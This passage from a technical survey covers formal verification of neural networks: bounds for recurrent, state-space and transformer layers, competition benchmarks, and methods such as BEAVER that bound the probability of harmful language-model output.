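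The queries were also fairly easy. Before the changes, each input repeated the same list of 40 numbers at every step, and the tool only had to show that the second most likely speaker would not overtake the most likely one. A proof therefore does not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could. The experiment shows that invariants can remove most of the extra computing time that longer inputs require, but it does not show that they work for networks with hundreds of memory units. The tool did not support LSTMs, which Jacoby and colleagues left for future work.

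Verifying a claim about sequences of unlimited length requires an invariant, such as a fixed bound on the state, that holds at every step. In the network hₜ = ReLU(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with inputs between −1 and 1, if the state is at most 2, the next state is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A state that starts at or below 2 therefore never exceeds 2. The bound holds because each step halves the old state before adding the input. The network that simply adds up its inputs has no such bound because its state can grow forever.

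*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for networks that repeat the same calculation until the result stops changing, and that always reach a single final state. Standard loop analysis would include all the intermediate states, although only the final state affects the answer. The paper's tool, Craft, keeps only a set that is certain to contain the final states, and the reported certified accuracies are 25% higher than those of earlier methods.

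Craft stops when the set after a step lies inside the set before it. This is quick to check for boxes, but boxes are too imprecise. Ordinary zonotopes are precise enough, but the exact check is too slow for large states, so Craft uses a restricted type of zonotope. The method does not transfer directly to an LSTM reading a sentence, because the input changes at each step and the state does not have to converge.

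### Star sets and recent work on controllers

Star sets are more precise than zonotopes. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines a star set as a centre, a list of directions, and a condition on how far one may go in each direction. This condition can link the directions, whereas a zonotope limits each one separately. A weighted sum changes the centre and directions but not the condition. Restricting a ReLU to its "on" or "off" case adds another condition.

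*NNV* (2020), the paper on the Vanderbilt tool, explains that both operations are easier with star sets than with general polyhedra. This makes exact analysis of a recurrent ReLU network possible, but every unstable ReLU can split a star set in two at every step, so the number of sets can still double repeatedly. The exact analysis does not work for LSTMs, because their gates are not piecewise linear. The 2023 work on audio classifiers extended NNV to LSTMs, and another group published a star-set method for recurrent networks in general the same year.

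Research on recurrent networks continues, partly for use in controllers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add two-valued variables to ordinary zonotopes so that one set can represent many separate pieces, such as the "on" and "off" cases of several ReLUs. A forward analysis calculates which states a system can reach from a given start, and a backward analysis calculates which starting states could lead to a given outcome, such as a collision. In a closed loop, the verifier has to track both the network's memory and the state of the machine it controls.

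### State-space models such as Mamba

Some newer language models use state-space layers, which are also recurrent. In a simple form, each unit computes

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ.

If a and b are fixed, the entire sequence is a linear function of the layer's inputs, so linear bounds lose no precision in this part of the network, however long the sequence is. An invariant is also easy to find. For example, if a is 0.9 and each step adds at most 1, the state never exceeds 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

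Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, computes a and b from the current input, so the layer can keep some information and drop the rest. The update then multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, as an LSTM's forget gate does, so the verifier must again use planes to bound the product. The invariant still holds if a stays at or below 0.9 for all allowed inputs. If some inputs can bring a close to 1, the limit rises steeply. It is 100 when a is 0.99, and there is no limit when a is 1.

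Mamba's recurrence is still simpler than an LSTM's because the factor a depends on the layer's current input but not on its previous state. Looser bounds on the state therefore do not loosen the bounds on a within that layer, which should slow the growth of errors over long sequences. But a full model stacks many such layers, and errors from one layer affect the factors in the next.

### The missing benchmark

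None of the 25 benchmarks that VNN-COMP used in both 2025 and 2026 includes a recurrent network, though one of the two new benchmarks without a published description could have a recurrent part. Earlier editions probably had no recurrent networks either, since the first used only ACAS Xu and image classifiers, and many later benchmarks stayed from year to year.

Ladner and colleagues reproduce a statement by the α,β-CROWN team that its bound-propagation library supports recurrent networks, and NNV has an LSTM extension. But the competition has not tested this support. The published results come from different networks, hardware and specifications, so they don't show which current tool is best at verifying LSTMs or how much the field has improved since 2020.

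A useful benchmark would test the tools on the same network at several sequence lengths, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, to separate the effect of length from the effect of network size. It should include a ReLU network as well as an LSTM so that more tools could take part. Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts would be a natural task. For a speech task, the allowed changes to the audio would have to be large enough for an audio file to store.

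The ONNX file format can store an LSTM as a single operation or as an unrolled series of simpler ones. The unrolled version would work with more tools, but it would hide the repetition that invariant-based methods use, so proposers could supply both.

An instance with a fixed number of inputs cannot directly express a claim about sequences of unlimited length, but it can express a step of the proof. A proposer could choose a range for the network's state and ask the tools to prove that one step from anywhere in that range stays within it. The inputs would be the old state and the new element, and the output would be the new state, so even the older version of VNN-LIB could express the question. The proposer would have to find a suitable range first, and the benchmark would test only how well the tools check such invariants.

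Small rounding differences can also grow from step to step in a recurrent network, so after a long sequence a tool's output may differ from that of the organisers' reference program by more than 0.0001. Since 2026, that has been the most a counterexample's output may miss the stated condition by without a penalty, while its input must meet the specification exactly. Properties that hold or fail by a clear margin would avoid most disputes caused by rounding.

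## What verifying transformers requires

A transformer's depth does not grow with the length of the text, so a verifier does not have to unroll it. But attention is built on the same products of two uncertain values that make LSTMs difficult to verify, and the number of these products grows with the square of the text's length. Softmax and layer normalisation add divisions in which the input affects both the numerator and the denominator.

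### One transformer block

A language model passes the embeddings of its tokens through a series of blocks with the same structure. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the lists that enter a block. An attention head computes:

- a query, a key and a value for every token, qᵢ = W_Q·xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K·xᵢ and vᵢ = W_V·xᵢ;
- a score for every pair of tokens, sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)/√m, where m is the number of entries in a query;
- the attention weights of token i, which are the softmax of its scores, aᵢⱼ = e^sᵢⱼ / (e^sᵢ₁ + … + e^sᵢₙ);
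- the output for token i, aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ.

The block combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to xᵢ. It then sends each token separately through a small feed-forward network and adds that output too. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers, comes before or after each of these two parts. In models that generate text, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

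The queries, keys and values are weighted sums of the block's inputs, so a verifier can compute them without losing precision. The same is true of the additions, but every other step in the block introduces an error.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, and each query has 64 entries. Each pair of tokens therefore requires 768 multiplications per block for the attention scores and another 768 for the weighted values. A ten-token text has 55 pairs, counting each token paired with itself, and so requires about a million of these multiplications across all 12 blocks. With the same number of parameters, a text of the model's maximum length, 1,024 tokens, requires about 9.7 billion.

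### Products of queries and keys

Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. Neither x − a nor y − c can be negative, so (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, which rearranges to a lower bound on xy. The other three pairs of limits work the same way. Together they give the McCormick bounds:

- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac;
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd;
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad;
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc.

As with LSTM gates, the bounds on each product are off by (b − a)(d − c)/4 at the centre of the region. An attention score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products, divided by 8. If every entry of the query and the key has a range of width 1, the bounds on the score at the centre are off by 64 × ¼ ÷ 8 = 2 in each direction. An error of 2 in a score changes its exponential by a factor of more than seven. If the ranges have width 0.1, the error is 0.02. Bounds on attention can therefore be tight for very small changes but useless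 for moderate ones.

Backward bound propagation needs a single plane on each side of the product, because keeping both candidate planes would multiply the number of cases from layer to layer. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, who published the first robustness verifier for transformers in 2020, always used the same one. The other plane is equally far from the product on average, so the better choice depends on how the rest of the network uses the product.

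Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, turn this choice into a familiar problem. If P and Q are the two upper planes, the lower of them is

min(P, Q) = P − ReLU(P − Q).

Replacing the ReLU with CROWN's lower bound, a line of adjustable slope α, turns this into the plane (1 − α)P + αQ, which is valid for any α from 0 to 1. Setting α to 0 gives the plane chosen in 2020. An optimiser can adjust the slopes for all the products in the network, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs, until the bounds prove the claim.

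Liu and colleagues tested this on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight had between one and six layers, each 512 numbers wide, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. The largest had about 9.4 million weights outside the embeddings, far more than the transformers in the ViT benchmark. Each model was tested on 140 tasks in which only one word's embedding could change, and for each task the team searched for the largest ε it could prove safe. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the 2020 method. With six layers, the proven ε was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times.

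These are the best cases rather than averages. The comparison also leaves out DeepT, a verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021. They reported that its average proven radii were 28 times as large as those of the 2020 method. They also used it to certify classifiers on long texts in which any word could be replaced by a synonym.

DeepT works with an extended form of zonotope. *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, a 2025 paper on fairness certificates, defines an ordinary zonotope as the set of all points

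c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and each g is a direction. In the approach that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes for language models, the verifier replaces each nonlinear layer with a linear function and adds an interval for the error.

Products are hard to handle because multiplying two zonotopes creates nonlinear terms such as β₁β₂ and β₁². This matters in attention because a token's query and key come from the same embedding. In the simplest case, both equal x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product x² is never negative, but the McCormick bounds treat the factors as unrelated and allow a value of −1 at x = 0.

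*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial zonotopes, which keep the squared and mixed terms. In the example, the verifier would keep β₁² and could use the fact that a square is at least 0. But multiplying two sets with 100 terms each gives 10,000 products, so to limit the size, the method keeps the largest terms and merges the others into a single error range.

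### Softmax

Consider two scores, both between −1 and 1. The first attention weight is

a₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

The numerator lies between 0.37 and 2.72, and the denominator lies between 0.74 and 5.44. A verifier that bounds them separately and then divides will place a₁ between 0.07 and 3.69, although no attention weight can exceed 1. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by e^s₁ gives

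a₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)),

in which the scores appear only once, as a difference between −2 and 2. The result is the exact range, from 0.12 to 0.88.

Even exact ranges for the individual weights lose information, because they leave out the fact that the weights always add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 5, the head's output is 5 whatever the scores are. But a verifier that uses only the range of each weight, 0.12 to 0.88, would place the output between 1.2 and 8.8.

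Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the proof depends on the constraint that the weights sum to 1. Three weights lie in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4, and the claim is that the first is always larger than the second. The ranges alone do not prove it, since both weights could be 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second can be at most 0.3. The first is therefore always larger than the second by at least 0.2.

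Researchers have tightened the softmax bounds in several steps. In 2023, Wei and colleagues introduced curved bounds that follow the function more closely than planes while remaining convex. GaLileo, a 2024 method, improved the linear bounds. Both methods bound the attention weights before accounting for how the rest of the network uses them.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) reverse this order in *Vertex-Softmax*. When backward propagation reaches the softmax, it has already produced a coefficient cⱼ for each attention weight aⱼ, so the verifier only needs the smallest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_K·a_K, where K is the number of tokens. This sum is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it is smallest when the tokens with small coefficients have their highest possible scores and the others have their lowest. To find where to divide the two groups, the verifier can sort the coefficients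 and try all K + 1 dividing points.

Take three scores between −1 and 1 and the coefficients 0, 1 and 3. The four candidates are:

| Tokens with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 1.33 |
| the first | 0.43 |
| the first two | 0.66 |
| all three | 1.33 |

The exact minimum is 0.43, while bounding each weight separately gives a lower bound of only 0.25. For 1,024 tokens, the method needs 1,025 candidates instead of the 2^1,024 combinations of highest and lowest scores.

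The next table shows the effect on small image classifiers that split a handwritten digit into patches and treat each patch as a token. The percentages refer to images the network classifies correctly. Vertex-CROWN is CROWN with the new softmax step.

| Task | Patches | ε | Certified by CROWN | Certified by Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
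| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gain is large when the network only has to tell two digits apart, but that task is unusually easy. With ten digits, most images remain uncertified at either ε. Networks with a complete block, including the feed-forward part, have results closer to those for ten digits. On pictures of clothing, the certified share rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at an ε of 0.02.

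Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also varied the number of tokens in artificial problems. Their method certified 18% of the problems with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. The longer problems were also harder, so the drop can't be attributed to input length alone. The average margin left after an attack fell from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, so many claims were barely true or false. The average distance between the attack's result and the proven bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

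This softmax bound is the tightest possible for any method that uses only a separate interval for each score. If there are two scores and they are always equal, each weight stays at 0.5, but this can't be inferred from the intervals. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values.

### Treating an attention head as a whole

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) attributes the difficulty of verifying transformers to the product of queries and keys, disagreeing with Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, who attribute it to softmax. He proves that a computer can efficiently find the worst case of an attention head, despite the softmax, if the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary. If the query also varies, the exact problem is NP-hard for inputs in boxes, even with two tokens.

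A fixed query is realistic only in a model's first block, where changing one word leaves the other words' queries unchanged. The first block then mixes information about the changed word into the others, so their queries also vary from the second block onwards.

The two positions are compatible because Ataei's proof concerns an obstacle to any exact method, while the experiments with Vertex-Softmax measure where an existing tool loses precision. Better softmax bounds can help current tools considerably without removing that obstacle.

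Ataei also explains why verifiers that handle one operation at a time give loose bounds. Consider x² + (1 − x²), with x between −1 and 1. The sum is always 1, but each of the two terms can reach 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets an upper bound of 2. Linear bounds don't help, because the terms that cancel, x² and −x², are not linear. The scores and values in an attention head depend on the same tokens, so the same looseness can arise throughout the head.

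His alternative is to bound the whole head in one optimisation problem. The problem includes variables for the products of uncertain quantities and conditions that relate these products to each other. It uses the exponential function itself as the lower bound and a straight line as the upper bound. The error of the resulting bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so a perturbation one tenth as large gives an error about one hundredth as large. With plain interval bounds, the error would shrink only to a tenth and remain the same fraction of the output's actual movement.

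On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Ataei perturbed each head's inputs separately, after layer normalisation. The results are therefore proofs about components of a pretrained language model, and nobody can yet combine them into a proof about the words it produces.

The method can also find the exact worst case for a head when the allowed changes are a list of token substitutions, even if the query changes. In a complete model, though, input substitutions produce continuous ranges of values in later blocks unless the verifier follows every combination separately.

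### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. With a small constant to prevent division by zero, it computes

zₖ = (xₖ − mean) / √(variance + 0.00001)

and then multiplies each zₖ by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the division is not, and it can magnify small changes enormously.

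Suppose a token consists of two numbers, t and −t. Their mean is 0 and their variance is t², so the first output is t/√(t² + 0.00001). As t rises from −0.01 to 0.01, this output rises from −0.95 to 0.95.

GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, and their variance is close to zero only if they are all nearly equal. Real text is unlikely to produce this, but loose bounds on the numbers may still allow it. The bounds on the quotient then become very wide.

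Normalisation also stops errors from growing without limit from layer to layer. The normalised numbers add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most their count. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that, however wide the incoming bounds are, none of d normalised numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is 27.7 for GPT-2. This limit is too loose to prove much by itself, because a typical normalised number is around 1 in size.

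Many studies avoid the division in layer normalisation. The models of Liu and colleagues only subtract the mean, which is a linear operation but makes them different from ordinary transformers. The ViT benchmark uses batch normalisation, which is also linear because it divides by a standard deviation fixed during training. Llama and DeepSeek models use a variant of layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean but still divides by a quantity computed from the input, so a verifier would have to handle that division in every block.

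### Feed-forward layers and expert routing

The feed-forward part of a block is the closest to the networks that verifiers already handle. In GPT-2, it uses smooth activations, the kind of function that GenBaB can split, instead of ReLUs.

Many newer models use gated activations. Each gated unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, g and u, and outputs g·σ(g)·u, where σ is the sigmoid. This adds another product of uncertain numbers. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of these units in each of its 32 blocks, or about 459,000 for every token, in addition to the products in attention.

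The output of a mixture of experts can also jump, as the output of the sign neurons does in the traffic-sign networks. If a token goes to expert A for one allowed input and to expert B for another, the two outputs may be far apart, no matter how narrow the input range is.

To leave out the inactive experts, a verifier has to prove that the selection never changes. If a model uses the eight highest-scoring experts, for example, the verifier can do this by showing that the same eight always score higher than every other expert.

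If this proof fails, the verifier has to deal with many possible selections of experts. DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight of 256 experts for each token in most of its layers, which allows about 4 × 10^14 selections for one token in one layer. Small input changes could produce only a tiny fraction of these, but the verifier would first have to establish which ones. The 2026 experiments on attention all use networks without experts, so it is unclear how often a verifier could prove that the selection stays the same.

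### From single layers to GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues attempted to verify pretrained models, including GPT-2 small, from input to output. They consider their end-to-end results the first for a transformer of this size. They allowed every number in every token's embedding to change by up to ε.

Zhang and colleagues' strictest results concern attention in the first layer. One claim was that a head always gives its largest weight to the same earlier token. They tried to prove this for two GPT-2 heads that other researchers had identified as attending to repeated names. At an ε of 0.0005, they proved it for one head in all 60 test sentences, but for the other head in only one sentence. At 0.002, they could not prove it for either head in any sentence.

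For deeper layers, carrying the polynomial sets through each operation creates too many terms. The method instead calculates, at the unperturbed input, how strongly each input number affects the result, and treats the layers up to that point as a linear function with an error term. For GPT-2 small, it keeps the 128 most important input numbers and adds the effect of the rest to the error term. These are 2.1% of the total, which implies that the test inputs were eight tokens long.

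This approach certified the predicted next token in 40% of cases at an ε of 0.002. However, these certificates are not strict proofs, because the size of the error term is estimated by sampling. For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues multiply the largest error they observe by a safety factor of 2. An extensive search found no counterexample in 450 tests across the two pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues also derive a rigorous error limit that needs no sampling, but on a four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so it would probably be too loose to certify much.

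The allowed changes were also very small. According to Zhang and colleagues, an ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so it doesn't cover any actual change of wording.

In a further test on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of the attention claims, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% could be true. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

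The George Mason University team behind NeuralSAT is also working on language models. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues cites a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*. An abstract domain is a type of set, such as a zonotope, that a verifier carries through a network. The report gives no results from the paper, so it doesn't show which GPT models or properties the method can handle.

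GPT-2 small is nearly as large as VGGNet16, so transformer research has moved well beyond the 76,000 parameters of the ViT benchmark. Mistral Large 4 still has about 8,500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and production models process thousands of tokens instead of eight.

### The ViT benchmark

Only the ViT benchmark directly compares several current tools on transformers that classify images when every pixel can change. Its two networks differ as follows.

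| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 by 16 pixels | 8 by 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| ε during training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The specifications allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255. The proposers removed images for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, and images that simple bounds could certify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

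ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported answers for all 200. Those answers could be right, because the attack had already eliminated most of the false properties. But that filtering also makes errors hard to detect. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool presents a valid counterexample, and this benchmark may have hardly any. Its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

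*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier case of this on the same benchmark, when the α,β-CROWN team found an error in Marabou, another verifier. Marabou passed part of the problem to a commercial optimisation program, which sometimes reported that no counterexample existed when one should have.

Other results do not settle whether ACT is reliable. On the regular track, it gave 1,558 correct answers and had ten incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. It took part in SAT ReLU, where the correct answers are known in advance, but not in SoundnessBench, which hides counterexamples from ordinary attacks. Its developers say it compares its bounds with sampled outputs to catch mistakes. No independent check of its ViT results seems to have appeared since the competition.

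The question also affects the ranking. If the organisers credited ACT with all 200 answers, α,β-CROWN received 61.5 of 100 points on this benchmark. That would account for 38.5 of the 56 points by which it missed a perfect score on the regular track.

A better test would use transformers with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The research behind SoundnessBench includes vision transformers, but the version in the 2026 competition has only simpler networks.

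### cGAN and Smart Turn Multimodal

The cGAN benchmark contains eight networks, some convolutional and some with vision transformers. Each generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimates the distance from that image. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The benchmark has 21 instances, with an average time limit of 17 minutes.

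The cGAN networks have only five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings, so a verifier can split the input ranges into small boxes, as it can for the lattice networks. If the boxes are small enough, even crude bounds for attention become fairly tight. Success on cGAN is therefore weaker evidence that a verifier can handle attention than success on ViT, even though the cGAN networks may be much larger. The same is true of LinearizeNN, which also contains vision transformer parts but has only four inputs.

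The benchmark smart_turn_multimodal, new in 2026, has one network and 50 instances, and allows about 100 seconds for each instance. Its name suggests a connection with Smart Turn, an open-source model that predicts from speech whether someone has finished talking. The benchmark has no published description, so the network's architecture, size and origin are unconfirmed.

Verification tools falsified all 50 properties, so the benchmark shows that they can load the network and find inputs that violate the specifications. To test whether the tools can also prove properties of the network, the benchmark would need to include some that are true.

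## What can be specified and certified about a full-size language model

A verifier needs a precise claim to prove. The ACAS Xu engineers could write down when an advisory is wrong. For a language model, describing a useful set of input texts is difficult, and defining an acceptable answer is even harder.

### Which texts a proof should cover

Local robustness works for images because slightly darkening a photograph produces another valid image, but text does not vary continuously. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each with one embedding, so almost every point near an embedding does not correspond to any token. A proof for a small ball around an embedding, as in the GPT-2 experiments, therefore usually covers only the original text.

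A larger ball around a token's embedding would contain other tokens, but not necessarily ones with similar meanings. Words such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings. A proof that a model gives the same answer for both might show that the model ignores an important difference.

Lists of allowed substitutions, like those ARC uses for LSTMs, avoid this problem, but the number of texts grows exponentially with the number of positions. With 20 positions and five options for each, there are 5^20 (about 95 trillion) texts. Checking a thousand of them per second would take about 3,000 years. A verifier could instead enclose the options in boxes, as ARC does, but propagating these boxes through attention would give loose bounds.

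Covering every text up to a given length is even less practical. There are about 10^47 texts of ten GPT-2 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that sees only a model's outputs may have to check every text in the set, since any text it skips could violate the property being verified. They conclude that verification needs input sets with some structure, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

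### Why "harmless" needs a stand-in

Some requirements for a response are easy to state exactly. A program can check whether it is valid JSON, stays under 200 words or contains an address from a given list. There is no such test for whether a response is harmless, because the same sentence about two cleaning products that form a toxic gas can be a warning or an instruction, depending on who asks and what came before. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to desirable behaviour often deriving from human ethics, which is not formal.

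Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure. Researchers therefore use an oracle, a program that accepts or rejects each finished response. The oracle may search for certain strings, apply rules for insecure code, or run another neural network that scores toxicity. The guarantees in *BEAVER* hold relative to the chosen oracle.

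A proof that uses a toxicity classifier to define harm can be mathematically correct and still be wrong about harm. A politely worded threat that the classifier fails to flag would count as acceptable, and a harmless quotation that it flags would count as a violation.

### Generation as a loop

One run of a language model produces only a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a response of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The probability of a response t₁t₂…tₙ to a prompt p is the product

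P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

A guarantee for one token weakens quickly over a long response. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being acceptable, given that all earlier ones were, a response of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of being acceptable throughout. To reach 99% for the whole response, the chance of an unacceptable token would have to be about one in 100,000 at every step.

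Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but the model still takes each token it generates as input for the next. Suppose a verifier proves that a thousand variants of a prompt all lead to the same first token. It can then append this token to every variant and attempt a proof for the second token. Once two variants lead to different tokens, the set splits, and each part needs its own proof for the rest of the response.

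In a conversation, the user's messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so the set of possible inputs for the second turn is unknown until the first turn is over. A claim about a conversation has to hold for everything the user might write at every turn, but a specification of the form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y" covers only one answer. Models that read web pages or use other software raise the same problem because the results also become input.

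### safeNLP and the embedding gap

The safeNLP benchmark shows what a conventional verifier can contribute to a system that processes language. It has two tasks related to safety. In one, a classifier has to recognise questions such as "Are you human?", because recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The other concerns medical queries, where a chatbot's bad advice could cause harm.

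The tools verify only the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT, which supplies its 30 inputs. Each specification starts with a sentence from the class that the classifier should recognise. Characters or words in the sentence are changed, and a language model, Vicuna, rephrases it. Sentence-BERT converts these variants into points, and the specification uses the smallest box that contains them. The verifier must prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

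According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances in 2026, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. Other tools made errors even on such a small network, with NeuralSAT incurring 86 penalties on this benchmark and nnenum 54.

A proof covers all the variants used to build the box and any other sentence whose numbers fall inside it. It leaves out several parts of the system:

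- Sentence-BERT, whose common versions have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, may place a new paraphrase outside the box.
- The box may contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the proven answer would be wrong.
- The chatbot may recognise the question and still give a bad reply.

A point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not amount to 662 misclassified questions. *NLP Verification* (2024), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, calls this mismatch between regions and sentences the "embedding gap". It proposes measuring how well verified regions generalise by automatically generating more variants of the sentences. Larger boxes cover more paraphrases, but they are harder to verify and more likely to include sentences that do not belong there.

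One proposal is to use verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. This could work well for the disclosure question. When the filter recognises that question, the software can return a fixed sentence without running the language model, so the guarantee no longer depends on the model. Few other questions, though, have one answer that is always suitable.

### BEAVER: certain bounds for one prompt

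BEAVER deals with the generation loop directly, but for only one prompt at a time. Given a model, a prompt and an oracle, it calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the response satisfies the oracle. It runs the model to obtain next-token probabilities and organises the possible responses as a tree, without analysing the weights.

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" (probability 0.7), "no" (0.2) or something else (0.1), and the oracle rejects the response "no". After "yes" or "no", the model ends its response with probability 0.9.

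1. The first run gives the three probabilities. No response is complete yet, so the bounds are still 0 and 1.
2. BEAVER continues with the most likely beginning, "yes". The complete response "yes" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the oracle accepts it, so the lower bound rises to 0.63.
3. The next most likely beginning is "no". As a complete response it has a probability of 0.18, and the oracle rejects it, so the upper bound falls to 0.82.

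The remaining 0.19 belongs to responses that BEAVER has not yet examined. The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time.

BEAVER's user sets a tolerance ε, which here is a probability and not a distance. BEAVER stops when no unexamined beginning has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always choosing the most likely beginning reaches this point in the fewest possible runs. This holds because a beginning can never become more likely as it gets longer, so BEAVER expands only the beginnings that every such method would have to expand.

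The number of runs BEAVER needs does not depend directly on the number of parameters. At any length, fewer than 1/ε beginnings can have a probability above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. With ε = 0.001 and at most 32 tokens, BEAVER therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs for any model. The experiments had a limit of 2,500 runs per prompt, and BEAVER usually reached its tolerance before that.

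BEAVER cannot yet give useful bounds for long answers. If a model gives each token in a varied text a probability of about one half, the probability of any particular ten-token opening is below 0.001. BEAVER would then stop before completing a single response, with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The largest has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet16. There were three tasks:

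- **Privacy.** The prompt gives five names with their email addresses, taken from the published emails of the company Enron, and then a sixth name. The oracle rejects a response of up to 16 tokens if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
- **Insecure code.** The model completes a program in C or C++ with up to 32 tokens, and the oracle applies a set of rules that detect insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model continues a provocative text with up to 32 tokens. The oracle rejects the response if the classifier Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5.

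Each task had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke violations. BEAVER labelled a prompt "risky" if it could prove that the probability of an acceptable response was below 90%, and "safe" if it could prove that the probability was at least 90%. It left all other prompts unlabelled.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
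|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The largest model left the fewest code prompts undecided, so size was not the main obstacle. But every model left between 40% and 54% of the code prompts undecided. The threshold is also lenient, since a "safe" prompt may still produce a violation up to one time in ten.

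A verifier could also get sound bounds by drawing random responses and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones, but it would waste effort whenever it drew the same response twice. With the same limit on runs, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling on the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many on the code task. The comparison also covers a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues, which gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful output and so cannot show that a prompt is safe.

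BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It processed 32 prompts at once and finished a task's 300 prompts in less than 25 minutes on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, or two GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. This hardware is within reach of many research groups, unlike the memory that bound propagation would need for a model of this size.

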